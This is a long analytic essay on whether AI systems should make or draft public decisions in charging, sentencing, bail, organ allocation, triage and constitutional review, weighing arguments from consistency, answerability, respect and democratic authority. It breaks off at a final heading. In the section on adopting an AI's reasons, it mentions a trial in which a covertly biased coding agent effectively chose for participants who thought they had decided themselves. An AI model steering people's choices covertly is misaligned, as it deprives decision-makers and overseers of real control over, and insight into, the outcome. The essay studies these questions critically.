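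Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that humans cannot keep the choice of values for themselves in this way, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. The liver score supports her, since its five-year limit was a technical convenience that also affected how old and young patients ranked against each other. Moor's defenders could answer that people chose the limit, so the computer only applied a human priority, even if nobody had noticed or announced it. That answer fails for the LLMs in the kidney experiments, which weighed drinking against age in ways no official had chosen.

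*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the term "values laundering" for hiding such choices behind an appearance of neutrality. It recommends that in major cases of this kind AI should clarify the choices, not make them. Step 1 of the argument for AI therefore needs the condition that people settle the ends, and how to trade them off, before anyone can say which decision-maker serves them better.

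### Inconsistent officials

A common argument for AI is that officials given the same case reach very different decisions. Prosecutors who read about the man in the train station brought anywhere from no charges to 11. Uhl and Pickett found wide variation under more realistic conditions, as described in the University of Cambridge's *PhD student's research suggests punishment in criminal cases closer to roulette*. They used a Polish exam for new judges, in which 232 candidates had six and a half hours to study the same court file of more than 100 pages and write a sentencing judgment. Some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. The candidates were beginners, but they had good reason to be careful because their careers depended on the result.

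Experienced judges differ too. *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes* (Hübert and a colleague, 2025) estimates that at least 38 percent of cases in the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, could come out differently before another panel. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses American government records, compared the sentences of judges who sit in the same federal courthouse. In half of the courthouses, the gap between judges' median prison sentences was 16 months or more. Some of this gap may exist because some judges had more serious cases. But if two people did the same thing, their conduct can't explain why one spends an extra year in prison.

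D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, saw the computer as a test of whether the rule of law is possible, because a program that could take over a judge's work would suggest that the law can determine results whatever the judge's personal inclinations. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, adds that an AI judge could tell people how it would rule before they act. Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run LLM applies them. Knowing the ruling in advance would help anyone unsure whether a plan is legal, provided the model gave the same answer later, which the commercial models that Chen tested sometimes did not.

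Much of the variation between judges may not be random. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) analysed thousands of bail decisions by 21 judges. The researchers set aside decisions that no reasonable model of a certain type could explain, then tried to describe each judge's remaining decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as pending cases and the defendant's age. The trees matched between 75 and 100 percent of these decisions, depending on the judge, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21.

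Most of these judges were fairly predictable individually, but two predictable judges can follow different rules. Replacing them with one system would mean choosing whose rule applies to everyone, and that choice needs a better justification than consistency. The decisions the researchers set aside may be mistakes or responses to something missing from the data. According to the paper, people need recourse to a human when the algorithm is wrong, the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual.

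Consistency can also come from rigidity. In the experiments by Katz and Zamir, people balanced the legal rules against what seemed just in the case. The LLMs' answers varied much less, but when told to follow the law they largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice they disregarded the law. Asking them to give reasons made little difference. Those models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance the two better. A court would have to test for that separately, because measuring how much a model's answers vary would not show whether it balances law and justice.

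### The same error in every case

The strongest reply to the argument from inconsistency is that a single system makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 200 officials decide 10,000 cases between them, and each gets 9.5 percent wrong, independently of the others. They will probably make close to 950 errors. Now suppose one system replaces them. There is a 90 percent chance that it gets 5 percent of cases wrong, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault makes it get half wrong. Its expected error rate is also 9.5 percent, but it will make either about 500 errors or about 5,000.

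A second opinion is also less likely to catch an error that everyone shares. If three doctors each have an even chance of missing a rare condition, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. If all three rely on software that cannot recognise the condition, a second or third opinion may add nothing. Human errors are not fully independent, since judges, for example, share training and prejudices, but officials rarely all have the same blind spot.

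Identical errors can also be harder to notice. A defence lawyer can point out that two prosecutors treated similar suspects differently. But if a formula makes the same error for every cancer patient, as the liver score did, there is no correctly scored cancer patient to compare them with.

Supporters answer that an error in a centralized system, once found, needs only one correction. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq prefers to base a right of appeal on complaints that the algorithm itself is faulty, rather than complaints that it got one person's case wrong. Individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them, and he expects appeals over algorithmic grades to make the results more regressive. But refusing individual complaints would make general faults harder to find, because people often discover them by asking about their own case, as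 Sarah Meredith did when she looked into her place in the queue for a liver.

### Delay and what officials can count

A slow decision can do as much harm as a wrong one, for example to someone waiting in jail for a hearing. Volokh expects AI judges to be cheaper and quicker, which would open the courts to people who cannot afford them now. Cox, though critical of the Better Decision Argument, accepts that speed sometimes serves a person's dignity and autonomy better than human involvement does.

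Some people never get a decision because they have to apply for one. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's work on American laws that let people clear their criminal records and regain the right to vote. Chien proposes that the state automate the administrative work that applicants now have to do themselves. The argument from caseload may be strongest here, because eligibility has a fairly clear standard if the statute sets definite conditions, and a correct decision benefits the person without taking anything from another applicant.

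In harder decisions, an office that judges AI by speed and other measurable results may neglect ends that it cannot measure. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that automated decisions often rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the nature of the decision changes. For example, if a county judged its bail system only by the missed hearings and new arrests that the Public Safety Assessment predicts, the best policy would be to jail everybody until trial. None of the scores measures the harm of jail, such as a lost job or a child left without a parent.

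An office could measure some of that harm too, and human officials also overlook things. So the objection is weaker against a system whose designers looked for goals it had missed than against one whose designers used whatever data they had. Some goals would still be hard to measure; no one has a good scale, for example, for whether a defendant felt that the court had listened.

### Rules that people can read

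Officials cannot fully report what influenced their decisions, but anyone can examine a written rule. The Edinburgh researchers could run patients through the liver formula and see how it treated the young, but they could not have asked a committee of surgeons to rank all those patients again with only their ages changed. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Coglianese presents Huq's view that machine errors are a reason to prefer humans only if they are harder to remedy than human errors, so the response to a flawed system should be a better system.

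This argument is sound for a published formula that somebody keeps up to date, but many real systems are different. The owner of COMPAS keeps its method private, and an LLM has no written rule to read. Even in the liver scheme, agreed changes were not made for years, so a correctable error may last a long time.

Lobel argues that the comparison is usually unfair to the machine. Critics list its failures without asking how often humans fail, partly because people prefer what they are used to. She would compare the two on present performance, how many people each can serve, how well outsiders can understand them and trace their failures, their prospects for improvement, and who is liable. These criteria are useful, but supporters can also apply a double standard by comparing today's officials with a machine that nobody has built. Lobel writes that the evidence shows tools such as COMPAS reduce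 racial bias overall. That may not hold for every tool, since the extra needless bail in Dane County would have fallen especially on non-white defendants.

Another problem with an idealised machine, according to Cox, is that its designers usually have to fix its aims in advance, even when they are unsure which aims are right. Suppose a court thinks theory A is 60 percent likely to be the correct account of what judges should do, and theory B 40 percent. In one case, A allows a ruling for either side, while B requires a ruling for the plaintiff. A judge who considers both theories will rule for the plaintiff, which is acceptable under both. A machine that follows only A may rule for the defendant and run a 40 percent risk of error for no benefit.

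The stakes can matter even when two theories support opposite decisions. Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.6 and theory B has a probability of 0.4. Under A, detaining someone is the better choice and release is a minor mistake with a severity of 1. Under B, detention is a grave injustice with a severity of 10. Detention then has an expected severity of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and release only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A machine built on the likelier theory would still detain the person. Designers could program it to weigh both theories, but they would have to choose and defend the probabilities and severities.

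Fixing a rule in advance may still do more good than harm. Cox gives the example of drivers who resolve not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving would put the car in a ditch. A machine could follow that rule reliably but fail when it meets a kangaroo, which a good human driver might handle. If kangaroos are rare and people keep swerving for squirrels, the machine may save more lives overall. In a public office, though, the equivalent of the kangaroo is a person with unusual circumstances, who may reasonably ask for somebody with the power to depart from the rule.

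### What better models change

Many of these objections rest on tests of older models, and AI had improved greatly by December 2026. An invented quotation in a charging memo or a missed asthma attack is evidence about the model that produced it, and a later model may not make the same mistake. As systems improve, people also lose more when an office declines to use them. Cox notes that in 2020 Huq still made an exception for difficult moral and political questions, partly because machines could not handle them. LLMs can now write plausible answers to such questions, so the exception needs a different defence.

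Competence at one task does not prove competence at another. An office that wants to use a new model for charging decisions has to test it on charging decisions and compare the results with its own prosecutors' decisions. For decisions without an agreed right answer, a stronger model may be harder to assess, because it can write a convincing justification for more outcomes.

The other objections do not depend on how capable the model is. A perfect forecast of how long two patients will live does not determine which of them should get the liver. A more accurate system still repeats its remaining errors, and an office may trust it in more cases and check it less. Expertise alone also does not give anyone the authority to decide. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that the law sharply limits the power of government agencies even where they know more than the legislature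 and the courts.

Eric Posner, who has tested AI judges, still wants humans to settle the most evenly balanced cases. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. An LLM's coin flip would be no less accurate, so accuracy can't be the reason for his preference.

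## The case for reserving some decisions for humans

Posner's coin flip suggests that people may want a human to decide even when a machine would do no worse. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and would keep certain decisions from an AI system even if it made fewer mistakes than any official. Their reasons concern how a decision is made: who answers for it, who has to live under it, who listened before it was made, and who had the right to make it.

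In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that the debate about AI judges has focused on outputs, such as whether rulings conform to the law, and neglected the process behind them. He illustrates the difference with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribes based on trial and error, and explains nothing. The free doctor studies the illness, talks with the patient, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Many people would prefer the free doctor even if both cured the same number of patients. Tasioulas thinks an AI judge would share many of the slave doctor's shortcomings.

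### Answerability

*Answerability* means being able and obliged to give one's reasons for a decision and to bear the consequences if those reasons are bad. The argument's premise is that when the state accuses someone or rules against them, it owes them a person who is answerable for the decision. An AI system can write out reasons, but it cannot commit itself to them and loses nothing if they are bad, so a person has to make the decision.

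The Albuquerque prosecutor put her name to the charge, so she had to defend it against defence motions, prove it to a jury, and explain it on appeal if necessary. According to an article in The New Atlantis, an LLM cannot meet this standard, and "greater accuracy does not close this gap". In the article's view, better models will probably make matters worse, because readers will more easily mistake a fluent memo for a considered judgment.

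Tasioulas makes a similar claim about courts. A human judge can commit to deciding according to the law and to standing by a particular ruling. He thinks this has value even for a litigant who is sure the ruling is wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose an algorithm herself but reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

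Supporters of AI reply that somebody is always accountable for the system, because officials chose to use it and engineers chose its training data. Tasioulas accepts this but denies that it is enough. A minister who introduced charging software could explain why it works well overall, but probably couldn't tell a particular suspect why he was charged with attempted murder rather than aggravated assault.

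A more awkward objection is that human officials often don't answer for their decisions either. Pulvino and colleagues note that outsiders rarely review prosecutors' decisions and that the law requires little or no disclosure of the reasons. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq adds that the US Supreme Court usually declines to hear cases without explaining why. Tasioulas responds that human judging at least allows for real answerability, which gives people something to hope for. That is little comfort to a suspect whose prosecutor never explains anything. But a prosecutor's office can require its prosecutors to write down their reasons, question them about those reasons, and discipline anyone who was dishonest or careless, whereas it can only correct or replace software.

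### Adopting an AI's reasons

If the AI drafts the reasons and an official signs them, it is less clear whether anyone is answerable. Tasioulas doubts that a machine's explanation is the right kind of thing for an official to adopt as a justification. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, and the program Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent suits from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such facts explain an output without justifying it. This worry has weakened since he first gave the argument as a lecture in 2021, because LLMs can now apply legal rules to facts in writing. But he also objects that a justification written after a decision may have played no part in it, which he calls a kind of "fool's gold", and this objection still applies to LLMs.

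An official could solve the problem by making the decision for the reasons given in the draft. Those would then be the actual reasons for the decision, whoever wrote them first. Judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and few people think this alone makes the judges unaccountable.

But an official's signature may mean little, as a plan in Nevada shows. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses the state's planned AI tool for disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the decision, while one who disagreed would revise the document and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

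A good test is whether the referee would have refused to sign if the reasons had been bad. A referee who has read the transcript and compared it with the draft might pass, but one with five minutes can probably check only that the draft reads well. That second referee will take the blame for a mistake they couldn't have prevented, and the investigation gives them another reason not to object.

Even an official who passes the test may not have made the choice. In the trial with the covertly biased coding agent, both options were reasonable, and most participants could defend the one they picked. Many could presumably have defended the other just as well if the coin had landed the other way. A prosecutor who adopts an AI's argument for aggravated assault could likewise answer every question about it, even though the AI had in effect chosen between two defensible charges. So answerability can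 protect a suspect from a baseless charge without ensuring that the prosecutor exercised her own discretion. A supervisor who cares about discretion should also ask which other charges the prosecutor considered before seeing the draft, and why she rejected them.

The argument is strongest for charging and constitutional review, where an official exercises the state's authority and the quality of the decision depends largely on the reasons. It is weaker for organ allocation, because a formula already determines which patient in the country gets the first offer, and the people who should answer for that are those who wrote the formula and keep it in use. In triage, the nurse has to act before anyone can ask for reasons. A patient whose stroke was missed can still demand an explanation afterward, but the hospital could give one from good records even if software had assigned the triage level.

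### Role reversal

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected the argument that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as technology improved, so they looked for one that would last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be liable to suffer their effects. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could later be a defendant. This reminds jurors that they might have been in the defendant's place, and it makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. An AI system does not meet this condition because it cannot be tried or sent to prison.

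Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the aim is to stop people from punishing others more harshly than they would accept for themselves, legislators who live under the criminal law could limit sentences, and an AI judge could apply those limits. On this view, human judges must be liable to judgment because they are human and may abuse their position, but this doesn't show that every judge must be.

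Defenders can answer that the relationship between equals is valuable in itself, so nothing else can replace it. But in practice the relationship is often weak. A well-paid judge could in theory be charged with stealing $13 worth of goods, but this is very unlikely. Juries come closer to the ideal because they include a wider range of people, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the jury trial as their central case.

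In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human decision, because by definition nobody can demand it. Tasioulas points out that written rules can contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. Software could apply such a guideline.

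A reason that nobody foresaw is harder to write into a rule. A capable AI might recognise such a reason too. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would then have to say that leniency is not mercy when it comes from something that can never need leniency. They may be right about the word, but a defendant who got a shorter sentence might not care whether it counted as mercy.

The argument is weaker for medicine. A transplant surgeon can develop liver disease and a triage nurse can have a stroke, but clinicians don't have to share their patients' risks to treat them well or legitimately. A man, for example, can be a good obstetrician. A nurse who rates a patient as less urgent is estimating danger, not passing judgment on a fellow citizen, so the accuracy of the estimate matters much more than whether the nurse shares the patient's risk.

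Role reversal seems more relevant to the rules hospitals use to ration scarce treatment. Choosing whether a liver should go to the sickest patient or the one who will benefit most means weighing competing claims to life, and almost anyone could end up on the waiting list. This is a reason for a transplant service to include patients and members of the public when it writes the rule, but not a reason to require that a human apply it.

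The argument applies to charging decisions, because a prosecutor is also subject to the criminal law. It applies less evenly to constitutional review. Judges must obey the laws they uphold, but a male judge who upholds an abortion ban will never need an abortion.

### Respect

The argument from respect holds that the state owes a hearing, before the decision, to anyone who faces punishment or a grave loss. That person has a point of view on it and may have something to say that no record contains. A hearing requires a listener who can understand what the punishment or loss would mean to them. If an AI cannot understand this, a hearing before it only collects data.

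Tasioulas describes a trial as a dialogue of this kind. Each side explains why its conduct was lawful, and the judge gives reasons that show he or she considered the explanation. Tasioulas cites the philosopher Antony Duff and others, who hold that a criminal trial is valuable for calling people to account as well as for finding out who is guilty. This would explain why someone who expects to lose may still want to be heard in court.

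Huq challenges several versions of this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He doubts that existing law values personal participation as much as its defenders suppose. Defendants mostly speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow formal procedures they may barely understand. Many of them find a court as opaque as an algorithm.

Huq also questions whether a human hearing is more dignified. An overworked official may rank people in a few minutes, take a dislike to them, or discuss their failings in public, while a machine is at least impersonal. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may not share it.

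Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reverse the argument from respect. They start from theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or ranks above them, and argue that automation can achieve this by removing officials' discretion. For example, a benefits applicant who depends on a caseworker's goodwill has reason to be polite even when the caseworker is rude. If fixed rules settled the claim automatically, the applicant would not have to please anyone.

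Another version of the argument holds that the state should treat people as individuals, not as members of a statistical group. Huq explains it with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees the blue screen knows its colour. The absent owner who assumes it is blue will usually be right, but would believe the same thing if the screen had turned red. Similarly, a court that convicted a man because most people like him were guilty would have convicted him whatever he had done. Such convictions would not deter crime, since obeying the law would not protect anyone from conviction.

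Huq replies that a machine can use evidence about the individual, and that human officials often rely on generalisations. LLMs strengthen his reply because they can read the witness statements in a particular case. Huq also says that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, as in bail decisions, and that a prediction about one person can reasonably be based on data about other people.

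These doubts are convincing for the decisions Huq mainly has in mind. He limits his argument to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which past data allow good predictions, such as those on bail and welfare claims. He excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial, and accepts that a person might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decided a question of moral reasoning. A criminal conviction blames someone, and blame seems to call for a reply in a way that a forecast does not. When officials only check whether an applicant meets fixed conditions, Sparks and Jayaram have the better argument.

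Prosecutors usually work from a police report and don't necessarily give suspects a hearing. The respect shown by a human hearing is therefore a stronger reason to have human judges at trial and sentencing than to have a human choose the charge. If prosecutors wanted to rely on this argument, they would have to start listening to suspects or their lawyers before filing charges.

In constitutional cases, respect requires the court to listen to the people whose rights are at stake, although the ruling will bind many others who never appear. In medicine, respect mostly requires explanation. People, not software, told Sarah Meredith that she would not understand the liver score, and a doctor could have explained it to her without the power to change her rank. A triage nurse also has to listen, if only because patients have information about their symptoms that the software lacks.

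### Authority

According to the argument from authority, when citizens reasonably disagree about what matters most, a body they have authorised and can hold to account should make the choice. Neither an AI system nor the company that trained it is such a body, however wise its choices.

Pulvino and colleagues apply this argument to charging. The United States is the only country that elects local prosecutors on a wide scale. Reformers introduced these elections in the mid-nineteenth century so that prosecutors would follow local values and answer to the people who lived with the results. Some recent candidates have won office by promising not to prosecute certain minor offences. But GPT-3.5 tended to recommend prosecution in such cases, including one in which a high school student was caught with a marijuana vape.

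If lawyers in a prosecutor's office started from an AI model's drafts, they could gradually undo a policy that voters had chosen. Pulvino and colleagues worry that more than 2,300 prosecutors' offices could come to defer to the values of a few companies, which answer to investors and tune their models to appeal to as many users as possible. Voters might not notice, because prosecutors seldom disclose their reasons. The researchers call this placing "a black box within another black box". A model update could also shift charging decisions in many counties at once, without an election in any of them.

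The worry applies to newer models too, even if they don't share the old model's specific bias. One that leaned towards leniency would be just as troubling in a county that had voted for a strict prosecutor.

One reply is that voters don't have much control over human prosecutors either. Most respondents in the train station survey worked in offices where front-line prosecutors decided alone, usually without binding guidelines. An elected prosecutor who put a written policy into software might carry out the voters' wishes more faithfully than one who relied on a hundred assistants.

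A legislature could also openly pass a law adopting a particular charging system. The system's priorities would then have democratic backing, and voters could remove the legislators who supported it. This is a good answer to the claim that only humans can apply democratic choices. The liver scheme is similar, since a public body issues the policy and software applies it.

However, legislators can endorse a system's values only if they know what those values are. They could debate a formula like the Public Safety Assessment and decide, for example, that a missed hearing should count for less. If they authorised an LLM, they would be approving priorities that nobody had written down. Fine-tuning the model on local policy might not be enough because, as Pulvino and colleagues note, users cannot guarantee that it will always reflect the values they intended.

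A legislature could reduce the problem by authorising one fixed version of the AI system, publishing its decisions in several hundred sample cases, and voting again before any update. Legislators also don't know how each human prosecutor will decide, but they can summon prosecutors and ask them.

Constitutional review is an exception, because a constitutional court exists partly to check the legislature. If the legislature chose the AI system that reviewed its laws, it would be choosing its own reviewer, and the next majority could choose another. Only the constitution or an amendment to it could properly give an AI system that power. Many constitutional judges are unelected, so their authority comes from the constitution and the way they gained office. An AI system wouldn't gain that authority by being better at legal reasoning.

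In medicine, the argument applies to the choice of aims. The developers of the liver score had no special authority to decide how many years of a young patient's future should count, even though they knew more about survival than anyone who had that authority. Setting a triage tool's threshold is also a value judgment, though a hospital's managers can reasonably make it for ordinary days. A rule for allocating ventilators in a pandemic probably needs public approval, because it would determine who dies.

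### What the public accepts

Surveys show some support for AI in public decisions, especially in medicine. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* reports an online panel survey of 172 laypeople in the UK. Of these, 69.2 percent found it acceptable to use AI in liver allocation, and 72.7 percent said its use would not make them less likely to donate their organs. Donors' reactions matter because even a fairer ranking could lead to more deaths if it put off enough donors.

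The participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency more than empathy or interpretability. They also worried that AI would dehumanise healthcare and overlook important nuances. Most thought that a patient's future contribution to society should not affect priority. The LLMs in the kidney experiments, however, gave weight to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant, so someone could support AI in general and still object to a particular model.

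*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave interpretable decisions. The preference for a human judge seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether a party felt heard. If so, the preference may weaken as AI systems become more accurate and people learn to trust them.

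People may see a decision made with AI as fair if a human has the final say, even if only nominally. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. On average, this arrangement eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 264 people, who rated a decision as less fair when told that it came from an AI judge, but rated one made jointly by a human and an AI much like a human's.

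Whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to decide depends on the decision. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment about redistributing money, in which more than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human. Yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideals of fairness.

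Acceptance is evidence about legitimacy for two reasons. People are more willing to obey a court whose procedures they consider fair, though Huq notes that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this. Widespread objections can also reveal a fault that experts have missed. Shany (2023) studied how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support as one criterion, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

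But people can accept a bad procedure or reject a good one. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to having people make the decisions. They found defective pipes at a far lower rate, according to Huq. The residents may have had understandable reasons, but the change left some households waiting longer for safe pipes.

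The finding about minimal scrutiny points to the opposite mistake. If people accept an AI's decision because a human barely glanced at it, an office can gain their trust without giving them any of the protection they think they have. Survey respondents are also judging strangers' cases. Someone facing prison may judge the same procedure differently, and most citizens' acceptance of it wouldn't answer that person's complaint.

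A survey can show a public body what people are likely to tolerate, but the participants authorised nothing, and nobody can hold them to account. The liver researchers therefore go too far when they suggest that public support, if larger studies confirm it, would give AI in allocation democratic legitimacy. Opinions also change, and according to The Regulatory Review, people may in time demand that governments use AI where they now prefer humans. A strong argument for reserving a decision for humans should still hold if that happens.

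### Reserving all of a decision or part of it

Some arguments for reserving decisions for humans would hold even if humans had set every priority in advance and an AI system applied them without error. Those arguments support leaving the whole decision to humans, while the others support only having humans set the priorities.

The arguments from role reversal and respect support reserving the whole decision at a criminal trial for humans. If an AI decided the case, the defendant would not be judged by an equal, and nobody capable of understanding a prison sentence would have listened to the defence, even if every priority were public and every verdict accurate. The argument from answerability also supports reserving the whole decision if answerability requires someone to take responsibility for each result, because an official cannot honestly defend a choice that was never theirs to make.

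The argument from authority usually reserves fewer decisions for humans. Once an accountable body has chosen how to balance urgency against years of life, it can let software rank the patients without losing any authority. The argument from role reversal is limited in the same way when applied to medicine.

This division works only if people can state their values before they see the cases. A transplant service can do so because much the same facts matter for every patient. The Albuquerque prosecutor had to weigh the risk of acquittal given one set of evidence, which no policy could have listed in advance. When the values become clear only in the details of a case, humans who want to choose the values also have to decide the case.

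Some scholars would reserve only appeals for humans. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people like her need an individual right to challenge an AI decision, in addition to rules that govern the whole system.

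Huq worries that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Whether they add more than they remove depends on who appeals. Suppose software refuses a benefit to 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the correct ones. Reviewing every case corrects 40 errors and adds 95. If 40 of the people wrongly refused and 160 of the others appeal, the reviewer corrects 32 errors and adds 16. But if one in five people in each group appeals, the reviewer corrects 8 errors and adds 19.

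So appeals make decisions more accurate only if people with a good case are considerably more likely to appeal than people without one. Huq fears that wealth and education will influence who appeals more than merit does. An office can help by showing people the facts the system used, since someone whose record contains another person's conviction will then see the mistake. Adam-Prassl (2026) argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the legal right to a human decision has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency instead of relying only on humans in the loop.

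If accuracy were the only aim, a second AI system might hear appeals better than a human. The reason for a human appeal must therefore be answerability or respect, and that reason is stronger for someone who has lost their liberty than for someone disputing a small payment. A human appeal also takes time, so it can do little for a patient in triage. For a transplant, a human has to hear the challenge while the patient is still on the waiting list, before a particular liver becomes available.

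## Setting the degree of human control by consequence

Many proposals set the human's role before a decision is made, based on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In Liu and Xu's version, AI may act alone on low-risk work such as data entry, needs supervision for moderate-risk work such as content moderation, and only supports a human decision-maker when the risk is high. Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) has a similar scheme, in which a human monitors low-risk systems, takes an active part in riskier decisions, and keeps the final say in critical ones. Canada's impact levels and the EU's risk classes are based on much the same idea.

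The principle is that the graver the consequence, the more control a human should have. A firm may follow a similar rule, letting a clerk approve a small refund but requiring a manager's signature for a large one. The manager signs because the firm expects the manager to judge better than the clerk, or wants someone senior to answer for the money. If the manager did neither, the size of the refund would be no reason to involve them.

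INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a prototype triage assistant built on small open-weight models. It matched the reference urgency level in 56 of 100 handbook cases, compared with a published figure of 59 percent for people, and under-triaged only two patients. The article argues that a human must make the decision because a missed emergency can be fatal, while a false alarm may only lead to extra tests. That follows only if a clinician using the tool would miss fewer emergencies than the tool does alone, and the article gives no figures for this.

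### The parts of a consequence

Severity is how badly an error hurts one person, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo the harm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, sorts an AI agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those software can undo automatically, those people can undo only with effort or compensation, and those nobody can undo. A draft charging memo has no outside effect until a prosecutor uses it. A filed charge falls into the third class, and a transplant into the fourth.

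People also have to notice an error before they can reverse it, so Kandikatla and Radeljić count how easily people can detect it as part of the risk.

The number of people affected depends on whether we look at a single case or at the rule behind it. Accepting one liver affects a few patients, but changing the allocation formula affects everyone on the waiting list. An office that looks only at single cases may assign a careful reviewer to each one and leave the formula to a technician.

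It matters who bears the harm of an error because it is seldom the person who decides. Needless bail harms the defendant, and a mistaken release may harm a victim. An error that causes $2,000 in total losses could take $2,000 from one person or $2 from each of 1,000 people. Most people would not treat those as equally grave, so an office should record who loses as well as how much.

### When human review is worth its cost

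Let *a* be the AI's error rate if nobody checks it, *h* the error rate when a human reviews its recommendations, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case, including any harm from the delay. Review pays when

(*a* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the AI gets 4 percent of cases wrong, review lowers this to 3 percent, and each review costs 20. Over 1,000 cases, review prevents 10 errors and costs 20,000, or 2,000 per error prevented. Review is therefore worthwhile if each error causes a loss of more than 2,000. If review instead raises the error rate to 5 percent, it is never worthwhile, and it does more harm as the loss from each error grows. The table shows the average net gain from reviewing one case.

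| Loss from one error | Review lowers errors to 3% | Review raises errors to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −15 | −25 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| 10,000 | +80 | −120 |

The two reviewers in this example may differ only slightly. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of its correct recommendations has a final error rate of about 3 percent. A reviewer who catches as many errors but wrongly overturns 3 percent has a rate of about 5 percent. An office that had not measured these rates could easily hire the second reviewer for its most serious cases, thinking this was the careful choice.

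Versions of this formula appear in several fields. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent condition for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses an older, simpler version, the cost-loss model, in which an answer goes to review if its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. If review costs 20 percent of that loss, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being wrong should go to review. This model assumes that the reviewer is always right, so in it higher stakes can only strengthen the case for review.

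The reviewer in the formula can also be an AI model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts written by AI. The instructions gave 27 minutes as the time for a full check and 10 hours as the time lost to a missed error, so a full check saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 4.5 percent. The model generally checked nothing when the stated error rate was well below that threshold and everything when it was well above it. At 5 percent, where the expected time was nearly the same either way, it checked every line in 54 percent of reviews. If a second model prevents more errors than an official does for the same cost, the formula favours the model.

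High stakes alone justify more effort to prevent errors, through better data, more testing, a second model or a human reviewer. They justify requiring a human only if the human reduces errors, or if there is a reason unrelated to outcomes, such as the need for someone who can answer for the decision or who has the authority to choose between values.

Delay can also do more harm when the stakes are higher. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time is scarce, so checking one draft delays all those behind it. The busier the reviewer, the riskier a draft must be to be worth checking. The delay may waste a few hours in an office, but in a crowded emergency department another patient may die because of it, so *c* and *L* are both large. If delay raised the cost of review in the earlier example from 20 to 60, the loss needed to justify it would rise from 2,000 to 6,000.

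### What the formula leaves out

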